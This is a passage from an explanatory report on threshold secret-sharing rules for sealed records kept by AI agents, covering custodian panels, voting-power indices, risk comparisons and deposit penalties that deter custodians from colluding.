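The index can reveal that a custodian has no power. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* gives the example of Luxembourg, which had one vote in the early European Economic Community. Every other member had an even number of votes, and a decision needed 12. If the others fell short of 12, they had at most 10, so Luxembourg's vote never made a difference. *Hierarchical Simple Games* (Gvozdeva, Hameed and Slinko, 2011) calls such a member a "dummy". On a panel with weights of 2, 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 4, the last custodian is a dummy.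 An operator could give that seat to a respected charity and advertise its oversight, even though the charity's vote would never affect the outcome.

Companies should not rescale the percentages to add up to 100%. On a 3-of-3 panel, each custodian has an index of 25%, or a third of the total. Adding a fourth custodian while still requiring three to agree raises each index to 37.5% but lowers each custodian's portion of the total to a quarter. Anyone who looked only at the portions would wrongly conclude that the original custodians had lost power. Felsenthal and Machover admit they once made this kind of mistake.

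The index also treats the power to open and the power to block as the same thing. In the table above, the trust company has 75% with a quota of 3, which lets it open every record alone, and 75% with a quota of 5, which lets it block every opening. The sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures in 1971. One is the fraction of successful combinations that a member could defeat by leaving, and the other is the fraction of unsuccessful ones that it could rescue by joining:

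| Quota | Trust company's power to block | Trust company's power to open |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% |

For sealed records, Coleman's two indices are more useful than the single index because they measure the power to open and the power to block separately. A custodian that can open records alone puts privacy at risk, while one that can block opening puts access at risk.

All these measures assume that every custodian is equally likely to agree or refuse, independently of the others. Penrose defended this assumption by arguing that representatives' future votes are hard to predict, but it describes disputes poorly. On the 2-of-3 panel with an arbiter, for example, each member has an index of 50%, even though the arbiter alone decides when the two companies disagree. The index can show when a rule doesn't give custodians the power its weights suggest, but not how they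 will vote.

### Building a required group

Many people would want a rule such as "a court and two of three trustees", so that neither the court nor the trustees can open the records alone. To set this up, the companies first split the key into one part for the court and one for the trustees. They then split the trustees' part among the three trustees so that any two can rebuild it.

The earlier example used a key of 7, with all arithmetic modulo 17. The split now has two steps:

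1. Pick a random number for the court, say 11. The trustees' part must bring the total to 7, so it is 13, because 11 + 13 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17.
2. Hide the 13 on a line with a random slope, say 13 + 6x, and give each trustee one point on it.

The pump-seal record then needs these contributions, calculated modulo 103 from the number 100 stored beside it:

| Custodian | Share | Partial result |
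|---|---|---|
| Court | 11 | 100¹¹ = 13 |
| Trustee 1 | 2 | 100² = 9 |
| Trustee 2 | 8 | 100⁸ = 72 |
| Trustee 3 | 14 | 100¹⁴ = 61 |

If trustees 1 and 2 take part, the arbitrator squares the first trustee's result and divides by the second's, working modulo 103, which gives 9² ÷ 72 = 14. Multiplying by the court's 13 gives 182, which reduces to 79, the same number that unlocked the record on the original 2-of-3 panel.

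All three trustees together can work out their number, 13, but without the court's number the key could still be anything from 0 to 16. The court's 11 alone doesn't narrow down the key either. The custodians can use the same two steps in joint key generation, so no dealer has to know the key.

Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, turned this into a general method. They write the opening rule as a formula and pass the key down through it. At an AND, they split the value into random parts that add up to it, one for each branch. At an OR, they copy the value to each branch. At a "k of n", they use Shamir's scheme. Each value that reaches a custodian is a share, so a custodian that appears several times in the formula gets several shares.

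Under the rule "a court or a regulator, plus two of three trustees", the court and the regulator would both receive the 11. This is simple, but their partial results would be identical, so custodians should sign what they send to show which of the two helped with an improper opening.

A threshold can also set how many groups must agree. In *Secret sharing in multilevel and compartmented groups*, Ghodosi, Pieprzyk and Safavi-Naini use Shamir's scheme within each group to recover a partial secret, then use it again to combine the partial secrets. The rule that requires two of three national groups works this way.

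*Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret* (Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, 1993; first published in 1987) describes an older method that can produce any sensible rule by giving custodians several shares of one threshold scheme. The method resembles the cabinet with 462 locks. The companies list the largest combinations of custodians that must not be able to open a record, create one piece of the key for each combination, and give that piece to every custodian outside it. Opening a record requires all the pieces.

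The court rule has four such combinations: the three trustees without the court, and the court paired with each trustee. The court gets one piece and each trustee gets two, so the panel stores seven pieces. Benaloh and Leichter's method needs only four. Both methods become impractical for most rules on very large panels, as Benaloh and Leichter prove for their own, but a panel of seven is far too small to have this problem.

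### What weights can't express

The rule with a court and two of three trustees can also be written with weights: 2 for the court, 1 for each trustee, and a quota of 4. No weights exist for the version that accepts a court or a regulator. Gvozdeva and colleagues use a way of proving such things by swapping members between combinations, and it works here:

- The court with trustees 1 and 2 can open a record. So can the regulator with trustees 1 and 3.
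- Now swap trustee 2 for the regulator. One group becomes the court, the regulator and trustee 1, and the other becomes the three trustees.
- Neither new group should be able to open the record. But the swap doesn't change the combined weight, which was at least twice the quota, so at least one of the new groups must still reach the quota.

Benaloh and Leichter give an even smaller example, "A with B, or C with D". Weights can't express this rule, because any weights that let both pairs open the secret also let the heavier members of the two pairs open it together. A vendor whose product supports only weights can't build these rules and may offer a near match. The companies should ask which extra combinations the near match allows.

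### Ranks and vetoes

Banks often let a few senior people or a larger number of junior people approve a payment. In Simmons's example, either two vice-presidents or three senior tellers can open a vault. Two separate threshold schemes would allow this, but one vice-president and two senior tellers couldn't open the vault together, even though a vice-president ought to be able to stand in for a teller. Ranked rules solve this by counting senior people in the junior group too.

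In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons explains that the parties to a treaty, by contrast, have competing aims, so none may substitute for another. Simmons describes a treaty under which an action needs two members of a Russian control team and two of an American one, so no number of Russians can replace a missing American. The manufacturer and the supplier are more like treaty partners than bank staff, so neither side's trustees should be able to stand in for the other's.

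A large enough group of juniors can always act alone under the vault rule. *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing* (Tassa, 2007) considers a stricter rule, under which three bank employees must sign a transfer and at least one must be a department manager. One solution is to split the key into two parts, then share the first among the managers with a 1-of-n scheme and the second among all employees with a 3-of-n scheme. Each manager then holds two shares.

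Tassa's own method needs only one share per person. It hides the key as a curve's value at x = 0, gives managers points on the curve, and gives other employees only its slope at certain places. If the curve is 7 + 5x + 2x², again modulo 17, the key is 7 and the slope at x is 5 + 4x. A manager assigned x = 1 gets 14, and employees assigned x = 3 and x = 4 get slopes of 0 and 4. The employees can work out the 5 and the 2 from their two slopes, but no number of slopes reveals the 7. With the manager's point, they can calculate it as 14 − 5 − 2 = 7.

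In this scheme, poorly chosen custodian numbers can let two people recover a key that should require three. Suppose a manager at x = 2 holds 8, and an employee at x = 1 holds a slope of 9. Subtracting twice the 9 from the 8 gives −10, which is 7 modulo 17, and 7 is the key. Tassa proves that numbering people in order of rank prevents this if the range of numbers is large enough. For buyers, this means an implementation of an unusual rule needs its own proof or an expert review, even if it looks like a small variation on Shamir's scheme.

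The best-known veto belongs to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting no. A permanent member can also abstain without vetoing the resolution, and Felsenthal and Machover point out that this is different from voting yes or no. Split keys have no equivalent of abstaining. If a court's share is required, a slow answer from the court blocks the opening just as a refusal does.

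Letting the three trustees act together if the court doesn't respond would remove the court's special role. The rule would become "a court and two of three trustees, or all three trustees", which is the same as any three of the four custodians. The shares can't enforce a 60-day wait for the court's answer, so the trustees could use the exception on the first day.

### Comparing four panels

The following comparison uses invented risks, with the highest for the two companies:

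| Custodian | Share misused | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or counterparty, each | 20% | 30% |
| Court | 3% | 5% |
| Regulator | 5% | 5% |
| Each trustee | 5% | 10% |
| Arbiter | 5% | 10% |

The flat 4-of-7 panel has both companies, the court, the regulator and the three trustees. The companies hold no shares in the two panels with required groups.

Under the required-groups rule, opening a record takes the court's share and at least two of the three trustees' shares. The chance that at least two trustees' shares are misused is 0.725%, and the chance that the court's share is misused is 3%, so the risk of an improper opening is 3% of 0.725%, or about 0.02%. The court is available 95% of the time and at least two trustees are available 97.2% of the time. Both are available 92.3% of the time, which leaves a 7.7% risk of lock-out. The final column below adds a common cause, a 5%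 chance of an event that exposes all three trustees' shares, such as a break-in at a hosting company they all use.

| Panel | Improper opening | Lock-out | Improper opening with the shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, counterparty and arbiter, 2-of-3 | 5.6% | 13.2% | 5.6% |
| Flat 4-of-7 | 0.11% | 0.67% | 2.2% |
| Court, plus two of three trustees | 0.02% | 7.7% | 0.17% |
| Court or regulator, plus two of three trustees | 0.06% | 3.0% | 0.45% |

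The shared event makes an improper opening about 20 times as likely on the flat panel. With three shares exposed, only one more is needed, and there is a 41% chance that at least one of the other four is misused. Under the court rule, the exposed shares are useless without the court's share, which has a 3% risk of misuse. The rule helps even if the court isn't especially secure. If the court's risk were 20%, which may be more realistic for courts where hackers had access to filing systems for years, the chance of an improper opening with the shared event included would be 1.1%, half the flat panel's.

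The protection doesn't help if the event disables the trustees' shares instead of exposing them. Neither rule with required groups can then open anything, and lock-outs rise to 12.3% for the court rule and 7.9% for the court-or-regulator rule, compared with 3.4% for the flat panel. A required group needs independent members even more than a flat panel does, because nobody outside the group can replace them.

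Adding the regulator as an alternative to the court cuts lock-outs by more than half, because the two are missing at the same time only 0.25% of the time. It also moves power to the trustees, who can now choose which authority to ask. The court's Banzhaf index falls from 50% to 25%, and each trustee's rises from 25% to 37.5%.

Which of the three larger panels is best depends on how much worse an improper opening is than a lock-out:

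| Best panel | Without the shared event | With the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 4-of-7 | Up to 48 times as bad | Up to 1.4 times |
| Court or regulator, plus two of three trustees | 48 to 131 times | 1.4 to 17 times |
| Court, plus two of three trustees | More than 131 times | More than 17 times |

The earlier estimates for the pump-seal records put this ratio at 4 or, if a lock-out cost much less, at 37. At either ratio, the flat panel is the best rule when the trustees are independent. With the shared event, the court-or-regulator rule is best at a ratio of 4 and the court rule is best at 37. The companies would learn more by finding out whether the trustees share a hosting company than by refining their cost estimates.

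The calculations treat the two companies' decisions as independent, which they aren't in a dispute. If one company refuses and the other cooperates, the lock-out rate is 10% for the arbiter's panel and 0.42% for the flat one. The rates for the other two panels stay the same because neither company holds a share in them.

### Matching the rule to the record

The arbiter's panel has the worst figures in every column, but it is also the cheapest, and for a modest deal the danger is lower than those figures. Of the 5.6% risk of improper opening, 4 percentage points come from both companies using their shares together. They are entitled to do that if the record contains only their own data, which leaves a risk of 1.6%.

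A flat 4-of-7 panel suits larger commercial dealings in which the parties have checked that the trustees are independent. The parties don't have to decide whose consent is always required, and two companies from different countries may find it difficult to agree on that.

The court rule makes most sense when a record contains many strangers' private information, as ChatGPT's conversation logs do. The users can't take part in the decision, but a judge can at least hear arguments on their behalf. Because the court's share is required, the other custodians can't open the record without it, even if they collude. Custodians on any panel can promise to wait for a court order, but colluding custodians would break that promise.

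Courts have drawbacks as custodians, so the companies could instead give the required share to a separate custodian whose only task is to act on valid court orders. If that custodian were as reliable as an ordinary trustee, the chance of improper opening would be 0.04%, but the chance of a lock-out would rise to 12.5%, so the custodian would need a well-tested backup.

The court-or-regulator rule is better for agents that could endanger the public, such as one that controls power grid equipment. After an accident, a regulator may need the record within hours, before a judge has scheduled a hearing. But the rule lets a regulator and two trustees open records without a judge, so an operator would have good reason to reject it for ordinary business records.

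If the logging software seals other people's data under a separate key, that key can have its own opening rule. The arbiter's panel rule could cover the quantity and delivery date of the pump seals, and the court rule could cover the employee's name and the rival quotes. The arbitrator could then settle the $54,000 dispute without anyone opening the name or the quotes.

### The cost of complicated rules

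Rules that combine AND and OR are easy to misread. Suppose a contract requires "the court and the trust company or the archive". If this means the court together with either of the other two, the risk of an improper opening is 0.3%. If a programmer reads it as either the court with the trust company, or the archive alone, the risk is 5.1%. Every opening that the companies intended would still work, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

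The companies should therefore list the smallest combinations that can open a record and the largest that can't, and test both lists on a dummy record. The lists are often shorter for a rule with required groups than for a flat one:

| Rule | Smallest combinations that open | Largest combinations that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 4-of-7 | 35 | 35 |
| Court, plus two of three trustees | 3 | 4 |
| Court or regulator, plus two of three trustees | 6 | 4 |

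Special roles also make vacancies harder to fill. Any suitable institution can take an empty seat on a flat panel, but if a court withdraws from the court rule, another trustee can't replace it without changing what the rule means. The contract should name a successor for each role and say who may approve a change of rule. Otherwise an operator could propose a change that looks like a small simplification but removes a veto.

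People make more mistakes with procedures they rarely use. Simmons describes a missile battery with twelve officers. Any two should be able to launch if headquarters is destroyed, but none should be able to launch in peacetime. Sending each officer a code during an alert would risk mistakes, because the codes would be unfamiliar. Instead, the officers receive their shares well in advance, and headquarters activates them by sending one more piece of information. Custodians of sealed records face less pressure, but they should also receive their shares and practice their roles before a dispute.

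Software for these rules is improving. The two-step split works with ordinary threshold decryption, but the custodians have to set it up together. *Silent Threshold Cryptography from Pairings* (Waters and Wu, 2025) presents an encryption scheme that supports rules built from AND and OR. In "silent" schemes like this one, each custodian can generate its own key without a joint protocol. *Silent Distributed Cryptography for DNFs and Threshold Policies from Lattices* (Afshar, Goyal and Yadugiri, 2026) covers thresholds and rules that list the acceptable combinations of custodians. Its scheme uses lattice-based cryptography, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Both are research designs, and a company that adopted one now would find few experts who could give a second opinion.

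There seems to be little evidence on how well the public understands such rules. "Four of these seven must agree" is easy to explain to an employee whose name is in a record. "A judge and two of these three trustees must agree" is nearly as easy to explain, and probably more reassuring. A table of weights is neither easy to explain nor reassuring, and as the 3, 2 and 2 example shows, it can mislead even a careful reader. If the companies can't state the rule in one sentence that allows exactly the same combinations of custodians as the software does, they should choose a simpler rule.

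## Setting penalties large enough to deter collusion

The comparison of opening rules used a fixed 5% risk of misuse for each trustee. That is a fair way to treat theft, but a custodian's decision to sell access to a record depends on the price. A trust company that would never risk its reputation over one order might reconsider if a buyer offered $80,000 for two years of orders.

The simplest rule compares the gain from collusion with the expected penalty. Suppose three custodians of a 3-of-5 panel can sell a record for $30,000, and each forfeits a $12,000 deposit if someone traces the leak. If tracing always works, they lose $36,000 in total and have no reason to sell. If it works half the time, they expect to lose $18,000, so the sale is still profitable. The economist Gary Becker analyzed crime this way in 1968.

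### Pricing a leak that keeps paying

Custodians who collude can sell access to every record under the key. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate how large the penalty must be when a single sale keeps earning money. Their main example is a committee that holds the key to pending blockchain transactions. Someone who reads these transactions before the blockchain processes them can trade ahead of other users. If enough members sell their ability to decrypt, the buyer can read current transactions and those of every later period that uses the same key.

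The calculation has these parts:

- S is a coalition, meaning any group of custodians who can open the data together.
- vᵣ is what the coalition could earn from a buyer's access to the data of period r.
- R(t) is the reach of a leak, the set of periods whose data the buyer can read after a leak in period t.
- δ is the discount factor. If it is 0.95, a dollar that arrives next period is worth 95 cents now.
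- κ is the total penalty that the coalition's members bear for the leak.

A leak in period t is then worth

Λₜ = sum over r in R(t) of δʳ⁻ᵗ × vᵣ

and the coalition has no reason to leak exactly when

κ ≥ the largest Λₜ over all periods t.

The panel is safe if, for every coalition that can open the data, κ is at least the largest Λₜ. In the model, a leak is public and ends the members' role, so a coalition can leak only once. Leaking in period t earns it Λₜ − κ, so no leak is profitable if κ is at least the largest Λₜ. If some Λₜ exceeds κ, the members can profit by behaving honestly until that period and then leaking.

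Lin and colleagues give a worked example with invented dollar amounts, in which each period's data is worth $50,000 and the discount factor is 0.95. If the leaked key works forever, the data's total discounted value is 50,000 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or $1,000,000. If it works for four periods, the total is 50,000 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³), or about $185,494. They compare these totals with an expected penalty of $200,000, based on a $500,000 fine and a 0.4 chance of tracing the leak.

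| How long the leaked key works | Penalty needed | Is $200,000 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| One period | $50,000 | Yes, four times over |
| Four periods | $185,494 | Yes, narrowly |
| Forever | $1,000,000 | No, it is a fifth of what is needed |

A fifth period would raise the requirement to $226,219, so this penalty deters collusion only if the panel changes its key at least every four periods and a leak can't include later keys.

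### Records that never become public

Pending transactions become public once the blockchain processes them, so a leaked key is worth nothing for past periods. Sealed records stay secret unless a dispute opens them, so a leaked key exposes past records as well as future ones. Lin and colleagues note the same problem with ballots and say that for data that is never released, their formula gives only a lower bound on the penalty.

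Suppose the manufacturer seals 24 monthly batches of records under one key, and each batch is worth $10,000 to a competitor. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the value of a leak depends heavily on whether the calculation includes old batches:

| Month of the leak | Value of current and later batches | Value of all batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $141,602 | $141,602 |
| 12 | $97,332 | $207,332 |
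| 24 | $10,000 | $240,000 |

On a 3-of-5 panel, three patient colluders would wait until month 24 and sell everything for $240,000, so each custodian needs a deposit of $80,000. A company that ignored old batches would set the total penalty too low, at $141,602, or about $47,200 per colluder. If a leak opened only one batch, a deposit of $3,333 per custodian would be enough.

Old records may lose value, since a ceiling price from two years ago is less useful for estimating today's. If each batch loses 5% of its value every month after sealing, the best time to leak is the middle of the period, when the sale is worth about $179,000. Each deposit could then fall to just under $60,000. The companies would need evidence for the 5% rate, because a record of price-fixing may become more valuable with age.

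The custodians can still sell all 24 batches in the third year, after the panel has sealed the last one, so their deposits have to stay locked for as long as the records are worth buying. Returning the deposits when the custodians say they have erased their shares would be too early, because any of them could have kept a copy.

### Why monthly keys may not help

Using a separate key for each month does not reduce the required deposit from $80,000 to $3,333 if the same five custodians hold shares of every key, because any three of them can sell all 24 keys at once. Lin and colleagues prove that when a coalition can leak several things, the penalty must cover the most valuable one. Their example is Shutter, a system for hiding pending transactions, which derives a key for each short period from one long-lived key. A leaked short-period key exposes only that period, but any group that can produce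 it also holds enough shares of the long-lived key to expose the rest.

The companies could instead use a different panel each month, which would limit how much any one coalition can expose. Each deposit would fall to $3,333, but the companies would need 120 custodians, whose deposits would total $400,000, the same as five custodians depositing $80,000 each.

Destroying old shares saves money. If the custodians erased each month's shares after six months, a coalition could never sell more than six batches at a time, and the deposit would fall to $20,000. Six months is too short for records about pump seals, where a buyer may have four years to sue, but it may suit records whose disputes surface within weeks.

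Even this assumes that colluders lose their role after the first leak. If the panel never notices an improper opening, the same custodians will receive next month's shares too. Lin and colleagues concede that if a coalition pays a single penalty and keeps leaking, it would collect the value of every later period, regardless of which keys are used.

They also describe devices that decrypt only the current period's data. The system replaces these devices after a leak. A panel for sealed records must be able to open a record years later, so it can't use the devices as described. It could use devices that take part in at most ten openings a month, which is plenty if 2,000 orders lead to five disputes. Custodians who sold these devices, or access to them, would expose at most ten records a month instead of all of them at once.

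### Making detection part of the deposit

The $80,000 deposit is enough only if the panel always catches colluders. Otherwise, the companies must set the deposit at $80,000 divided by the chance of detection. With the 0.4 chance from the worked example, each custodian would have to deposit $200,000.

Even a 0.4 chance of detection may be optimistic. *TEE-BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) cites a 1991 estimate that a price-fixing cartel has a 13% to 17% chance of being caught in a given year. At 15%, each deposit rises to about $533,000, and the five deposits to $2.7 million. If tying up that money costs the custodians 5% a year, the companies would pay roughly $133,000 a year to protect records worth $240,000. At that price, most companies would do better with a cheaper panel and less sensitive records. Another approach is to try to raise the chance of detection by rewarding colluders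 for reporting one another.

The buyer's behavior can also expose a leak. A supplier that always bids just below the manufacturer's secret ceiling will eventually attract attention. Lin and colleagues extend their model to leaks that produce new evidence each time the buyer uses them. Suppose each batch the buyer uses has an independent 5% chance of revealing the leak. If the buyer uses one batch, the chance of being caught is 5%, and deposits of about $66,700 are needed. Using all 24 batches raises the chance to 71%, and deposits of about $113,000 are enough. The larger leak is worth 24 times as much, but deterring it takes less than twice the deposit. Detection through repeated use helps less with old records, since someone can read two years of prices in an evening and use what they learn only once.

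### Dividing the deposits unequally

Custodians differ in what they can afford. A trust company may be able to deposit $120,000 when a university archive can manage only $20,000. Lin and colleagues show that the cheapest set of deposits solves a linear program, a standard type of problem that a spreadsheet can handle:

The deposits should minimize d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, subject to the constraints that no deposit is negative and that every coalition that can open the records has together deposited at least the value of its best leak.

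A 3-of-5 panel has ten possible groups of three, and the main conditions require each group's deposits to total at least $240,000. Each custodian belongs to six of the ten groups, so adding the ten conditions shows that six times the total of all five deposits must be at least $2.4 million. The total must therefore be at least $400,000, and equal deposits of $80,000 reach that minimum.

If the archive deposits only $20,000, any two of the others must make up the remaining $220,000, so each of the four must deposit $110,000 and the total rises to $460,000. Colluders look for the partners with the smallest deposits, so a large deposit from the trust company can't compensate for small ones elsewhere. Shamis and colleagues prove a similar result, that in their model, if any profitable coalition exists, the members with the smallest penalties can form one.

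If a larger group of custodians can charge more to collude, their combined deposits must match the higher price. Suppose a buyer would pay $500,000 to involve all five custodians, because nobody would be left to report the collusion. Five deposits of $80,000 total only $400,000, so each would have to rise to $100,000.

The conditions should cover only improper openings. On the pump-seal panel, the manufacturer and the supplier can legitimately agree to open a record containing only their own data. If neither posts a deposit, one of them could collude with two of the three neutral custodians, so each neutral needs a $120,000 deposit, for a total of $360,000. If the record also contains rival quotes, the two companies could read them with the help of just one neutral, so each neutral would need a $240,000 deposit.

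### Custodians who can't be fined

Courts and regulators can't normally post deposits, and taking money from a public budget would punish taxpayers more than the official who leaked. The linear program shows how many such custodians a 3-of-5 panel can have:

| Custodians with no penalty | Deposit from each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 | $120,000 | $480,000 |
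| 2 | $240,000 | $720,000 |
| 3 | No amount is enough | None |

If t custodians must agree to open the records, z custodians bear no penalty, and a leak is worth V, each of the others needs a deposit of V ÷ (t − z). The formula fails when z reaches t, because the custodians without penalties can then open the records by themselves. They have no deposits to lose, so any positive offer makes collusion profitable. Raising the other custodians' deposits doesn't help, because their agreement isn't needed.

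The opening rule also affects the total cost of the deposits. If opening a record requires a court and two of three trustees, and the court faces no penalty, each pair of trustees must have $240,000 at stake. Each trustee must therefore deposit $120,000, for a total of $360,000. If the companies replace the court with a private custodian that can post a deposit, it is cheapest for the custodian to deposit the whole $240,000, since no one can open a record without it. But the trustees would then risk nothing, and a thief who stole the custodian's share could recruit any two of them for a small bribe. Spreading the deposits among the custodian and the trustees is probably worth the extra cost.

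#### Penalties other than deposits

An official who leaks a sealed record may face prosecution or lose a job and a pension. The companies can count these losses in the linear program, but only if they estimate them cautiously. For example, if a court clerk would lose $400,000 in future pay and has a 15% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $60,000. The other four custodians would then each need to face an expected penalty of $90,000, instead of $120,000 if the clerk had nothing to lose. Losing office is a weaker threat to judges with life tenure.

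Legal penalties are also slow and uncertain. Mangipudi's *Realizing Information Escrows and Efficient Key-Management Using Threshold Cryptography* argues that suing a custodian over a leak is expensive and slow, and that it is hard to establish who was responsible. Taking a custodian's deposit avoids the lawsuit but still requires proof that the custodian was responsible.

The threat of prosecution does little when the institution itself wants the record. If a regulator opens records to build a case, its staff may be praised rather than dismissed, so the companies should count the regulator's penalty for such openings as zero. Deposits don't help against a court order or a secret government notice either, because a custodian that must forfeit $80,000 for obeying the law will refuse to join the panel. But an exception for legal orders gives colluders an excuse, so custodians should have to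 show the order to an independent lawyer or judge whenever the law allows it.

The risk to their reputation can deter large companies from colluding. Shamis and colleagues consider cloud companies that host secure hardware and could extract its secrets by working together. They estimate that a breach would cost a company worth $1.8 trillion about 7.5% of its market value, or $135 billion. They assume that an attack takes three companies, has a 15% chance of detection, and can extract 6% of the value at stake before someone stops it. Under these assumptions, the threat to reputation alone protects about $1.19 trillion.

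That result won't apply to a university archive or a small nonprofit. It also assumes that colluders divide the proceeds equally. Suppose a trust company would lose $15 million if caught and its two partners would lose nothing. With equal division, the trust company joins only if the records sell for more than $7.9 million. If its partners give it nearly all the money, slightly more than $2.6 million is enough. Lin and colleagues let colluders divide the proceeds as they like, which is the safer assumption when setting deposits.

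### Estimating what a buyer would pay

Penalty calculations should start with the buyer's gain, which may be very different from the owner's loss. Publishing an employee's name could harm the employee and earn a buyer nothing. For pending transactions, Lin and colleagues suggest estimating the gain by replaying past trades with and without early access, then adding a margin for extreme cases. The manufacturer could replay past negotiations in much the same way. If it paid $5.00 per seal for 1,200 seals but would have paid up to $5.40, a supplier who knew that limit could have gained at most $480 on that order.

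When setting a penalty, the margin for extreme cases matters more than the average profit. Lin and colleagues use data on 196,691 attacks in which someone traded around another user's pending Ethereum transaction. The median profit was $24.07, but the largest was $20,084.01, more than 800 times as much. If one leak exposed 32 periods, a penalty based on the median would be $770, and one based on the maximum would be about $643,000. The value of agent records probably varies at least as much, because most contain routine orders and a few might reveal a merger.

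The operator could also choose the figure itself. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, propose this for cases where a system's designer can't tell what a secret is worth. The client, here the operator, declares the value it wants protected and pays a premium, and each custodian deposits more. If collusion is discovered, the deposits compensate the client up to the declared amount. The client can't profit by exaggerating the value and then colluding with the custodians, because its compensation comes out of their deposits. The premium discourages it from tying up their money needlessly. If several clients use the same panel, the custodians must cover the sum of the declared values.

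Penalties work best when they protect something with a market price, such as a cryptocurrency wallet. Kelkar and colleagues warn that decrypted text in general could be worth any amount, and that it may be impossible to design good penalties if its value can jump suddenly. In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues set their penalties for secrets worth no more than a fixed cap. The companies can set a cap for sealed records and keep anything obviously more valuable out of the batch, but an agent may have recorded something worth far more than the cap without anyone noticing.

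Insurance can cover part of the remaining loss. Onramp's *Could the institutions protecting a multisig vault collude to steal your bitcoin?* advertises up to $50 million of cover for collusion or fraud in a service where three institutions hold the keys and any two can move the money. Onramp's clients keep more than $1 billion in the service, so the policy covers less than 5% of the total. Insurance also pays the victim without costing the colluders anything, unless the insurer recovers the money from them, so it is a useful supplement to deposits but a poor replacement for them.

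### Two schemes for collecting the penalty

A penalty deters collusion only if someone can collect it. In *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019), each custodian pays a deposit to an escrow service, which can be a program on a blockchain. A colluder who proves to the service that custodians colluded gets a reward, and all the other custodians lose their deposits, even those who did nothing wrong.

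Each deposit must exceed 2R ÷ (t − 2), where R is the value of the secret and t is the number of custodians needed to open it. For records worth $240,000, each deposit must exceed $480,000 on a 3-of-5 panel and $240,000 on a 4-of-7 panel. On a 2-of-3 panel, no deposit is large enough.

The $480,000 is six times the $80,000 deposit that Lin and colleagues' condition requires when detection is certain. In the simplest case, $80,000 would be enough here too, because a colluder with one share would get a third of the $240,000 by staying silent and a profit equal to one deposit by reporting. The other $400,000 is a safety margin against people who control several shares and against side contracts, in which colluders pay one another to keep quiet or agree to forfeit extra money if anyone reports.

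Yakira and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a lottery worth $1 million (assuming the amounts are in dollars). The 250 participants deposit $10,000 each, and 226 of them must cooperate to produce the winning number. Collusion is unprofitable as long as nobody controls 113 of the participants, which would take deposits of $1.13 million. But 25 participants can stop the lottery by refusing to cooperate, so if they do, the escrow service destroys everyone's deposit. This would be a bad rule for sealed records, because a custodian is sometimes right to refuse.

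*Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and Kate, 2021; later version by Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that keeps a message secret until a condition is met. Custodians put down deposits, which they get back when the condition is met. Until then, anyone who obtains the secret key can take the money. The user gives the custodians different information, so that if they collude, at least one of them can take the others' deposits. Colluders also lose their place in the system. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, custodians who care about money won't collude. A prototype ran efficiently.

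Most sealed records never lead to a dispute, so their custodians could wait forever for the condition that releases their deposits. The contract would need an end date, and the companies would have to choose one late enough that the records would no longer be valuable by then.

Both schemes assume that custodians want to maximize their profit, so they don't account for a custodian with a grudge, a government agent or an employee under threat. They also accept the secret key as proof of collusion, but custodians who use threshold decryption never need to assemble that key. Kelkar and colleagues show that colluders can counter the schemes by putting up deposits of their own and agreeing to punish anyone who reports.

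Finally, the penalty works only if colluders can't withdraw their deposits before the deposits are taken. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) examines blockchains whose operators post deposits on the same chain they run. A large enough coalition can block the transactions that would take its deposits, then withdraw the money. For the same reason, the trust company on the pump-seal panel shouldn't hold the panel's deposits. A bank with no share of the key could hold them, and it should release them only after a long notice period, even to a custodian who has left the panel.

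## Making colluders report one another

Before anyone can take a colluder's deposit, someone has to prove the collusion, and colluders leave very little evidence. Three custodians on a 3-of-5 panel can exchange partial results in a private chat. Usually only the colluders and their buyer know what happened, so several research groups have tried to get the evidence from them. Competition authorities do something similar with price-fixing cartels, where the first company to confess can escape the fine.

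### Tracing a decryption tool

A buyer who wants lasting access to the records might ask three custodians for their shares. Even if the buyer later revealed those shares, they wouldn't prove who sold them. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, explains that in common threshold schemes, enough custodians to open a record can also calculate everyone else's share. On the earlier 2-of-3 panel, custodians 1 and 2 can work out the line 7 + 5x from their shares, so they can sell custodian 3's share. They can also sell the rebuilt key, which is the same whoever rebuilds it.

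One remedy is a threshold scheme in which any program that can decrypt can be traced to at least one of the custodians who built it. An investigator runs the program on test inputs, often deliberately malformed ones, and sees what it decrypts, without having to understand its code. If tracing identifies only one of three colluders, that custodian's deposit has to cover the value of the whole leak.

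Someone still has to hand the program to the investigator. Colluders can prevent this by keeping the program and running an anonymous service that unlocks records on request and shuts down if a request looks suspicious. Boneh and colleagues expect many buyers to dislike such a service, because the colluders would read the data first and could use it themselves. That is a good argument for blockchain trades, where seeing the data a few seconds early is worth money, but it is much weaker for sealed records. A trust company has no use for a ceiling price on pump seals, and the supplier wouldn't mind if the trust company saw it.

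### Turning an improper opening into evidence

In *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) want the act of colluding to produce proof of it. Signing every share isn't enough. Anyone who received custodian 1's signed share could show it to a judge, but custodian 1 can remove the signature before passing the share on. Colluders can also use multiparty computation, which calculates a joint result from private inputs. Each enters a share and they learn the ceiling price, but nobody sees the key or another custodian's share.

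Recovering the secret in their scheme requires an enormous number of hash calculations. One computer can do these quickly, but they assume that a multiparty computation can't. Some colluder therefore has to do the calculations alone, and in doing so obtains proof against another colluder. Even the dealer and all the other custodians together can't produce a false proof against an honest custodian.

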